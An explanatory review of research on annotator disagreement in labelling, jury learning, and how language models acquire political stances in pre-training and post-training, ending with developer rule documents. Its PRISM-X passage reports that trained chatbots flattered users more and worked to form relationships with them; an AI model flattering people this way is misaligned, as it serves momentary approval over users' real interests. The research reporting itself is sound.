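|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 30% | 16% |
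| The religious minority | 70% | 84% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 6% |

The comment and the voting rule are the same in each row. None of the annotators has made a mistake, so better training or stricter checks would not help the newspaper decide which row to use.

### Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs

Many researchers explain differences like these by annotators' identities and opinions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies of how Americans' views relate to which posts they rate as toxic. Conservatives, and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would let through insults against Black users and block their ordinary conversation.

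Ratings of safety also vary between groups. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) describes work by Aroyo and colleagues, who collected far more safety ratings than usual for each conversation, from people in two parts of the world. Ratings differed between the regions, and a single person's rating was not always reliable. Goyal and colleagues similarly found differences when they recruited African American and LGBTQ annotators to rate toxicity.

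*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tested whether annotators' demographic groups affect their labels and concluded that the effect can be statistically significant, though such an effect can still be small. The paper measured annotators' bias by how well they identified positive and negative cases, which assumes that somebody already knows the right answers.

Gordon and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect. They trained several models to predict how individual people would rate a comment's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier, which makes the same prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90 points on average. A model that was also given each person's gender, race, education, politics, age, religiousness and parental status was off by 0.81. When the model could also learn from the person's earlier ratings, the error fell to 0.61.

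Knowing seven facts about a person therefore removed only a tenth of the error, and knowing the individual removed about twice as much again. Some of that second improvement may have little to do with opinions, since some people generally give higher ratings than others. A requester who knows that an annotator is a conservative woman of 50 still knows rather little about how she will rate a particular comment.

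Small differences between individuals can add up to unfair treatment of a group. The ordinary classifier, which gives a single answer for everyone, was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for white ones. When a filter applies such answers to millions of comments, it repeatedly serves the same people badly.

### Instructions and the power to refuse payment

Another view is that annotators' opinions matter less than they seem to, because annotators are seldom free to act on them. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that research on removing annotators' bias treats the requester's answer as the truth and overestimates annotators' freedom. They would rather ask who has the power to decide what the labels mean.

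For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images. They found that people higher up imposed the classifications, and that most of those involved took this for granted.

The larger study is Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). Between 2019 and 2021, they studied three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. They interviewed 41 workers, 6 managers and 8 people who order data, analysed 210 instruction documents, and did some of the tasks themselves.

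Many of the instructions reflected an American view of the world. In one task, workers had to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous", categories that made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. In another, workers had to judge whether images were racist, but the instructions excluded a type of image that Miceli and Posada considered clearly antisemitic.

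Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker who labelled hateful posts, said that a requester might not count a demand to kick Latinos out as hateful, though a Latino would. He said that an answer the requester disagreed with would be marked wrong. If he gave the expected answer, the dataset would contain a label from a Latin American worker that reflected an American company's opinion.

The instructions often included threats. One document told workers "We value your individual opinion" and warned that people who gave "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". Platform workers could not send comments to the requester. At the Argentine company, workers could raise doubts with their managers, but these rarely reached the client.

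Requesters need some way to stop people from clicking at random to collect the fee, but checking each answer against an expected one penalises honest dissent as well as carelessness. Suppose a platform pays only for answers that match the majority of five annotators. One annotator finds the comment from the earlier example offensive, and knows that about 30% of the others do too. She will earn the fee 35% of the time if she calls it offensive, and 92% of the time if she calls it harmless. If everyone answers with the fee in mind, the annotators will appear to agree, although none has changed their mind.

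Deferring to the requester can also be reasonable. Most of the Argentine workers told Miceli and Posada that when unsure, they accepted the client's interpretation, because the client knew what the product was for. An annotator who applies a newspaper's rules against her own taste is doing what the newspaper hired her to do. The labels then record the newspaper's judgement, so it would be misleading to describe them as showing what people find offensive.

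Miceli and Posada found the Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups and personal recommendations, so the people they interviewed may not be typical of workers on the platforms. The interviews are good evidence that requesters can override annotators and sometimes do, but they can't show how many labels would have been different if the workers had answered freely.

### Varying the instructions and the annotators

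An experiment could help show whether annotators disagree mainly because of their backgrounds or their instructions. Researchers would recruit annotators from different groups, give them the same comments and assign the instructions at random. If backgrounds matter most, the same gaps between groups should appear under every set of instructions. If instructions matter most, everyone's labels should change in similar ways when the instructions change.

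The best study of this kind is *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, by Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022). They asked 1,013 Americans which of 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage contained an argument. They recruited nearly equal numbers of liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person followed one of four guidelines, chosen at random, and judged about ten sentences. Every sentence received 16 labels, one for each combination of group and guideline.

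The guidelines came from earlier research and varied in strictness. The loosest accepted any opinionated claim, while the strictest required evidence that clearly supported or opposed a position. A sentence such as "the minimum wage destroys jobs" could pass under the loosest and fail under the strictest.

The gaps between the groups varied widely between guidelines, and more demanding guidelines did not consistently produce larger ones. Conservative men disagreed most with the other groups. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also trained models on the labels, and the models' performance differed significantly for some groups and guidelines.

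Bias in the labels depends on both the annotators' politics and the instructions they receive. How much an annotator's politics matters depends on what the requester asks, so a survey of annotators' opinions can't be used to predict how biased their labels will be. A requester can change how much the annotators' backgrounds matter by rewriting the instructions, without replacing anyone.

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6, using definitions assigned at random. For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about slanted choice of words, 3.40 when it was about grammar that shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. All three definitions come from published research on linguistic bias. Adding explanation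 and examples to a definition made little difference.

Wessel and colleagues put the effects of annotators' politics and attitudes to gender at no more than 0.10 points in either direction. This seems to support the view that instructions matter more, though if that limit applies to each step on their eight-point political scale, annotators at opposite ends could still differ by as much as 0.7 points.

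The definitions also explained little of the variation, accounting for 4.4% of it for linguistic bias and 0.3% for political bias. People given the same definition still disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.56 for political bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, but Wessel and colleagues could not measure how much because nobody rated the same article twice.

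The definition mattered most for articles near the middle of the scale, except when people judged bias by context. The choice of definition will therefore affect borderline cases most, which are the ones people argue about.

Both experiments varied the wording of the instructions, but neither tested what happens when annotators lose money for giving an unwanted answer. Miceli and Posada's argument is mainly about the power behind the instructions. To test it, researchers would also have to randomly assign the payment rule, paying some annotators for every careful answer and others only for answers the requester accepted.

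Requesters who want reliable labels should first decide whose judgement they want. Wessel and colleagues cite work by Röttger and colleagues on hate speech, which distinguishes instructions that ask for annotators' own views from instructions that ask them to apply a rule. The two kinds of instruction produce very different datasets from the same posts. Disagreement between annotators who are applying a rule usually means that the rule is unclear or that someone has misapplied it, but when annotators are giving their own views, their disagreement is part of what the requester set out to learn. A requester who threatens not to pay for wrong opinions is treating annotators' views as if they were attempts to apply a rule.

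Published datasets often don't make clear whose policy their labels follow. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of research on abuse, reports that datasets define equivalent concepts differently, which makes most public ones incompatible. A team that combines several datasets to get more examples may be mixing different requesters' policies without knowing it.

### Pay, place and working conditions

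In recent studies, academic researchers usually report how much they paid participants. Wessel and colleagues (2026) paid an average of £14.34 an hour, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, paid £12. Both teams told participants about the research and obtained their consent.

Much less is public about commercial work. Smart and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most annotators on the big platforms live in poorer countries and often earn poverty wages, and that reliable numbers are hard to find because companies keep them private. The 2025 transparency index found that large developers disclose little about whom they pay to produce data. Miceli and Posada's detailed account ends in 2021, so it can't show what those platforms pay now.

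Much of the evidence on disagreement comes from annotators who were paid by the hour and had little reason to fear giving an unpopular answer. The Venezuelan workers, by contrast, did many tasks for a few cents each and could lose access to the work. Disagreement may therefore be much less visible in commercial datasets than in academic ones, even if the annotators' opinions vary just as much.

Working conditions also affect the data. Instructions were not always in the workers' own language, and some workers relied on Google Translate. Workers also wrote and shared Spanish guides to the tasks. This was a sensible way to help each other, but the majority-vote calculation assumes five independent opinions, and five matching answers may all come from one person's reading of the instructions.

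Poverty can influence which data exist. The platforms paid a few dollars, instead of a few cents, for photographs and recordings, and the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed wanted these tasks despite the loss of privacy. One task asked for pictures of family members, including children. At the Argentine company, staff photographed their own and their relatives' identity documents so that a client could train a program to spot forgeries. Managers had to reassure the staff but could not reveal much about the project because of a confidentiality agreement.

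Tiredness may also affect annotators' ratings, though not always. In Wessel and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 176 seconds on the first article and 104 on the sixth, but their ratings did not drift up or down. However, they read only six articles, and a person paid per image to label all day has much more reason to hurry.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A requester doesn't have to take a vote. The simplest alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers and train the model to predict it. If 30% of annotators find a comment offensive, the model's target is 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. The usual loss function for probabilities is then

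−[0.3 × ln *p* + 0.7 × ln(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when the model's prediction *p* is 0.3. A model trained on the majority votes of five annotators would learn to predict about 0.16 for comments like this one.

This can change what readers see. A newspaper that considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm will hide comments with scores above 1/6, or about 0.167. With the same threshold, it would hide this comment if it had trained its filter on the full distribution and publish it if it had used majority votes.

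Keeping the full distribution of annotators' answers can also make a model more accurate. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), researchers asked crowdworkers how pairs of text passages were logically connected, for example as cause and effect, when no word such as "because" made the connection explicit. Models performed better when they learned from all the answers. The task has little to do with politics, so this suggests that disagreement contains useful information even when values aren't involved.

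A distribution of labels doesn't show who disagreed. If the 30% who object to a comment are scattered across the population, a newspaper may decide to accept their annoyance. The same 30% is much more worrying if nearly all of them belong to the group the comment insults.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating of a chatbot's answer to an anonymous profile of the rater. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first described their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the answers. They received no guidelines about what made an answer good.

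The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Compared with the whole sample, people in the United States ranked Google's PaLM 2 four places lower, and people in Africa ranked a model from the French company Mistral seven places higher. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot.

Kirk and colleagues also used the data to simulate small panels that each chose one model for everyone. Among Americans, a panel of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population at least as well as those picked by a representative panel of 100, but suited non-white people less well. No model pleased everyone, and Americans chose even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

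All of PRISM's participants spoke English and worked on one online platform, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited participants back to test whether they would prefer a model trained on their own ratings. In *PRISM-X*, 530 of them compared four models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model adjusted to their individual ratings over an ordinary one, but they liked a model trained on everyone's ratings almost as much. The average participant had originally given only about 46 ratings, which may be too few to learn much about anyone.

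The result is mildly encouraging for developers who want one model for a diverse public, provided the raters are diverse. But both trained models flattered users more and did more to form relationships with them. People reward this in a short conversation, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues worry about its long-term effects. Even an honest rating of what someone liked at the time can be a poor guide to what is good for them.

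### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning, a way to decide explicitly whose labels a model should follow. The person building a filter fills twelve jury seats by choosing the jurors' characteristics, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The jurors are annotators from the training data, and a model predicts how each of them would rate a new comment.

For each comment, the system randomly selects 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It then uses the median of the 100 averages, so that a few unusual juries can't decide the result. It can also show the jurors' predicted votes and find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

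The system's predictions were reasonably good. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, its prediction of the average rating was off by 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier predicting combined labels was off by 0.41.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries for a fictional platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the original annotators, who were 74% white. The share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large, but non-binary people were very rare among the original annotators. Many moderators said they wanted jurors from the groups that the sample comments attacked.

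These juries reached a different decision from the ordinary classifier on about 14% of comments, especially those that had divided the annotators. Jury learning is also more accurate than the ordinary classifier, so the two would probably have disagreed on some comments even if the jury had matched the original annotators. The 14% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of jurors, which could be measured by comparing two juries within the same system.

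### Who chooses the jury

One objection is that choosing a jury is a political act. Someone could fill the seats with racists so that a filter tolerates racism, or silence a group by leaving its members out. Well-meaning moderators also make a political judgement when they give extra seats to the targets of abuse. A critic could say that these moderators decided the result in advance and used the jury to make it look fair.

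Gordon and colleagues accept that jury learning can produce a racist model and doesn't guarantee fair results. They reply that every classifier trained on people's labels already has a jury, made up of whoever happened to do the labelling, and that most developers never look at it. Choosing the jurors openly at least lets other people see the choice and object to it. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries and let the public test other combinations. They compare this to the American rule that lets a party in court challenge the removal of a juror.

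This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a majority vote is neutral. The vote also gives some people more influence than others, and its result can depend entirely on who was in the pool, as the example of the religious minority showed. The answer is weaker against the objection that the company still chooses the jury. Publishing the choice doesn't let users change it, and Gordon and colleagues themselves warn that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its decisions.

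The builder fills the seats mainly by race, gender and politics, but in Gordon and colleagues' own tests such characteristics predicted poorly how a person would rate a comment, so two juries with the same description can reach opposite verdicts. The system reports how often this happens, which a majority vote does not, but reserving a seat for a Black woman does not guarantee that any particular view is represented.

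The predicted jurors don't deliberate either. On a real jury, one member can explain why a phrase that looks harmless is a threat, and the others may change their minds. Predicted jurors can only repeat the pattern of annotators' past ratings, and those annotators may not know that their ratings are being used this way. If they rated comments under narrow instructions, with their pay at risk, the jury will reproduce the answers they gave for the requester, whatever they privately thought.

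## Where a language model's political stances come from

A comment filter learns one kind of judgement from a limited pool of annotators, so its builders can find out whose judgement it follows. A chatbot trains on text by many millions of people, then on examples and comparisons that its developer selected, and it answers questions about immigration, taxes and war. Its stance on a contested question is whether its answers are for, against or neutral.

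A language model can acquire a political stance in pre-training, from text written by many people, or in post-training, from the choices of the few people who designed that stage, whether or not they intended it. Researchers can look for the source by putting the same questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it. However, a base model only continues text and may not answer the question, in which case it is hard to tell whether it has no stance or just doesn't show one.

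Earlier research mostly attributed models' political stances to their training text. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) trace this view to Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who showed in 2017 that software picks up associations with gender and race from its training text. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues found that the political slant of a model's pre-training text predicted how it behaved on contested topics. The same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with opinion surveys. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* that the answers of models tuned on human feedback were closest to the opinions of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. This left open whether the text or the tuning was responsible.

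### Counting left-leaning documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured political leanings in both the training text and the models. They chose Falcon 2, Pythia and the smaller Olmo 3 (7 billion weights), whose training collections do not overlap. They drew a random sample of between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pre-training collection, leaving out code and mathematics, and also took documents from two of Olmo 3's post-training collections. Two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

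| Collection | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
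| Compared answers | Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere. The post-training collections contained less politics, but what they had was more one-sided.

Ceron and colleagues next looked at eight policy issues, such as the welfare state, migration and environmental protection. Another language model classified each document as supporting or opposing the policy. The score for a collection was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two, so 70 documents in favour and 30 against would give +0.4.

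To compare language models' political stances, researchers used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which help people in seven European countries find the party closest to their views. One statement was that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. The researchers worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The models generally favoured a larger welfare state, more environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics and restrictions on migration.

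The models' stances closely matched those in their training text. Across seven pairings of a model with a collection of training text, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Olmo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pre-training collection. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the example answers was only slightly higher, at 0.96. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and could have been due to chance, because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

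Each of these correlations is based on just eight data points, one per issue. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.98.

The collections also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the four used for pre-training. Suppose a model has a correlation of 0.92 with the collection it trained on, and that collection has a correlation of 0.96 with another. The model's correlation with the other collection must then be at least

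0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77,

even if the model never saw a word of it. A high correlation therefore can't show which collection a stance came from. It fits the idea that models absorb opinions common among people who write in English online, but it would look much the same if post-training data containing those opinions had done the work.

Labelling errors add further uncertainty. On a test set of news articles, the two labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. But they labelled about 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 neutral, so if they mislabelled even 2% of neutral documents as political, those errors would make up nearly a third of the documents labelled political. A separate check, which used the known leanings of news outlets instead of a language model, found the same imbalance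 in three of the four pre-training collections. This makes the direction of the imbalance fairly certain, though not the exact ratios.

### Choosing between countries

Bladon and Bent attribute models' political stances to post-training. They studied seven base models and the chat models built from them, from three Western and four Chinese developers. They wrote 79 short stories about disputes between two unnamed countries, then filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries.

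In one story, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down, killing the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, and the second says the flight was deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. A model that really prefers one country should choose it for the first question and the other country for the second. Bladon and Bent also swapped the order of the countries and wrote versions of the stories in which the other side was the aggressor.

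They read the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B as its next token, without waiting for a full answer. They then took the natural logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, called the log-odds. A score of 0 means even odds, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base model scored −0.15 on China, indistinguishable from neutral, and its chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. The other Chinese developers' models changed less.

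| Developer and model | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models, from Google, Meta and the French company Mistral, moved against China. Six of the seven shifts therefore went in what Bladon and Bent call the developer's direction. For the Western companies, this means away from China, not necessarily towards their own country. Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on France when prompted in English, and reached +0.45 only when prompted in French.

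Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, at least six would go the expected way 6.25% of the time, and the usual two-sided test doubles that to 12.5%. A second test, which takes the size of the shifts into account, gave 3.2%. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that where a company is based influences the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers, as well as post-training.

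The Qwen result doesn't depend on counting developers, and it persisted across several checks. With invented countries, Qwen's chat model favored "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, while Mistral's favored "Bretherland" most. Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score from +3.09 to +1.37 but did not remove the preference.

In another check, Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and the model chose China about as often as the other country. Few people ask a chatbot for a single-letter answer, so the higher score probably overstates how much an ordinary user would notice the preference.

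All 14 models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently. The main results also use only the 31 of 79 stories in which most models gave opposite answers to the two questions. This filter removes stories where the wording determines the answer, but it also selects stories by how the models behaved, which could exaggerate the preferences. A looser filter that kept 75 stories produced effects in the same directions.

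The hardest problem is with base models. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.0004, so its score is almost no evidence of its preferences. Qwen's gave them more than 99%, but it could have been treating the prompt as a quiz and guessing a letter. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that the test doesn't bring out. They tentatively think post-training created Qwen's preference, but they cannot rule out that it only made an existing one visible.

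### Which part of post-training

Bladon and Bent could not tell which step of post-training caused the shifts, because companies disclose too little about the process. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided this problem by doing the post-training themselves. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested each one repeatedly during the process. The tests used 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from the PRISM conversations. For each question they collected five free-form answers, and a language model estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

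One study compared two popular sets of example answers for supervised fine-tuning. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca consists of synthetic tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share barely moved and the supportive share rose by 0.15. The models were reproducing the stances in their training examples, since 72% of WildChat's examples on the test topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

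Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to teach it politics. A team that chose between them for convenience would also be choosing, without knowing it, how often its model takes sides. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, a model known for refusing to take sides. If so, the stance of a model trained on WildChat comes partly from decisions OpenAI made about GPT-3.5.

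Bhatia and colleagues then tried three preference optimisation methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, on two widely used collections of compared answers, and concluded that the methods caused "minimal to no value drift". The table shows how the share of supportive answers changed with one of the collections, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
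| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Some of these changes are not minimal. SimPO's shift of 0.27 on immigration means that roughly one answer in four moved to the supportive side. That is larger than Alpaca's shift of 0.15, which Bhatia and colleagues treat as evidence that fine-tuning sets a model's values. The results support a weaker conclusion, that example answers usually move a model further than preference data, whose effect depends heavily on the method and topic.

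Bhatia and colleagues explain the smaller shifts by the data. In most of the pairs, the better and worse answers took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. DPO shows why this would matter. For each pair, its loss is

−ln σ(β[*r*(better) − *r*(worse)]),

where *r* is the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made an answer, β is a constant and σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^−x), the formula that turned the comment filter's sum into a probability. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. If both answers support immigration and one is merely clearer, the model learns to be clearer, and its support for immigration stays about where it was.

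To test this, they had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked the supporting answers as better. On immigration, DPO now raised the smallest Llama model's share of supportive answers by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from the fine-tuned version. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

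A wider gap between the answers can therefore move a model's stance a long way, but on this topic it clearly did so with only one of the three methods. Models trained with PPO and SimPO had moved at least as far with the ordinary data, although the two sets of runs may not have started from the same fine-tuned model.

### How far the findings conflict

Ceron and colleagues found that a model's political stances are mostly in place before post-training, while Bladon and Bent found that post-training creates them. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Suppose a base model scores +0.1, +0.2 and −0.1 on three issues, and its chat model scores +0.3, +0.6 and −0.3. Both sets of scores have the same correlation with the training text, because correlation ignores overall strength, but a measure of strength would show that post-training tripled it. This is close to what happened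 with Olmo 3, whose stances changed in strength during post-training but kept their direction.

The subjects also differ. People have written a great deal about welfare and migration, and a model can learn what they usually say. Far less text discusses whether Indonesia or Canada was right to shoot down an imaginary aircraft, so a model may have less to learn from. Unlike the Allen Institute for AI, which made Olmo 3, Alibaba also works under Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes.

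A base model with a neutral score may still have political content. If it argues for both sides, it could score near neutral on average while producing plenty of partisan text. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.1 model. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster for the American people, and "Donald Trump's presidency was" by calling it a disaster for the environment. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice.

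The chat version described each subject and listed arguments. Tam also tracked a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguishes Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. The chat version varied along this pattern less than a quarter as much as the base model, but the pattern was still there, and researchers could make the chat model produce partisan text by amplifying it. Tam found the pattern in the chat version, so the base model's scores on it are only a rough measure. On this evidence, post-training selected one of the many ways of speaking the model had learned and did not remove the political content.

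*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) also gives direct evidence that pre-training text can change a finished model's stance. The researchers took Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and gave it extra pre-training on one of three kinds of Chinese document: news that the government had scripted, other news from state-controlled media, or a random sample of web pages. They then gave every version the same ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of document had weaker effects.

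When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. The experiment shows that text alone can change a model's political answers, but not how much it does so in practice, because the extra articles were concentrated at the end of pre-training.

Such text is common, however. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one large public training collection shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which means that much of the text had spread through other people's pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries (2026)*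 has since identified state media from 136 countries in pre-training collections. Commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested could complete some of the state's stock phrases from memory, and Messing, one of the team, reports that newer models do so at much higher rates.

A small group can shape a model's political stances through its pre-training text as well as its design, even though many people write that text. A government that dictates the news can fill a collection with one opinion under thousands of names. Developers also decide what to leave out. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes how a model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their pre-training text. They argued that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects, so the surviving pages do not show what Russians think. Their argument is reasonable, but the filtering still meant that a few people shaped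 the stances in the text.

### An experiment that would decide more

The best way to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training would be to vary both. Researchers would prepare two collections of pre-training text that were alike except that one mostly supported a policy and the other mostly opposed it, and train a base model on each. They would then post-train one copy of each base model on supportive examples and another on opposing examples. If the finished models' stances varied with the pre-training text whichever examples the models saw, the stances would come from pre-training, and if they varied only with the examples, they would come from post-training. The effect of the examples might also depend on the pre-training text, in which case neither stage alone would explain the stances.

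A third kind of post-training, with no political content, would make the two base models easier to compare, because it would teach both to answer questions without pushing either towards a side. The content would need to be chosen carefully. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences (2026)*, researchers fine-tuned models to prefer either coastal or southern sports teams and expected each model to adopt the politics of the region whose teams it preferred. Instead, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, perhaps because they had learned to express opinions. Factual questions would probably be safer than questions about sport.

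Researchers have already run each half of this experiment. Waight and colleagues kept the post-training the same and changed the text. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) compared two chat models that different developers had built from the same Llama base model, so the post-training differed. They gave each model social media posts with randomly generated profiles of the posters, asked whether the posts were true, and calculated how much a poster's job affected the answers. The model trained with Tülu 3, an open set of post-training methods, was more likely to doubt people in lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point, but the model with Meta's own post-training was not.

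AlDahoul and Zaki also followed another model through each stage of training. The base version treated people in lower-status jobs as slightly more trustworthy than others, but this reversed during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that Bhatia and colleagues found most influential. Distrusting people in lower-status jobs is not a political stance, and none of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested showed this effect. But following a model through each stage would work just as well with questions about immigration.

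The test questions would need to vary too. Tam argues that tests which force a model to agree or disagree may create the left-wing lean they measure, because they rule out the balanced answer the model would otherwise give. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The models did this while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The task changed their rankings of the countries much more often than chance would explain, so a stance that appears in only one format reflects that format as much as the model.

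The experiment could show how much a particular change at each stage moves a stance, which is what a developer needs to know. Even a perfect version would not show whether the text or the examples matter more in general, because the result would depend on how much each was varied. If the two collections of text differed much more than the two sets of examples, for instance, the text would seem to matter more.

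### Rules that developers write down

Post-training can unintentionally change a model's political stances, but some developers also publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. Two of the best known are Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which has had several versions since 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold firm positions on some moral questions. In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI rules out any use of its models for genocide, torture, persecution or mass surveillance. On questions that divide voters, the companies mostly tell their models how to answer, not which side to take. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. It also warns against false balance where the facts are clear. In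 an earlier update, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI told its models to avoid steering users with an agenda.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard limits, which nobody outside the company can change, from defaults, which a user or a business can override. Objectivity is a default, but only an explicit instruction can override it. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided speech in favour of higher taxes. OpenAI has also promised never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

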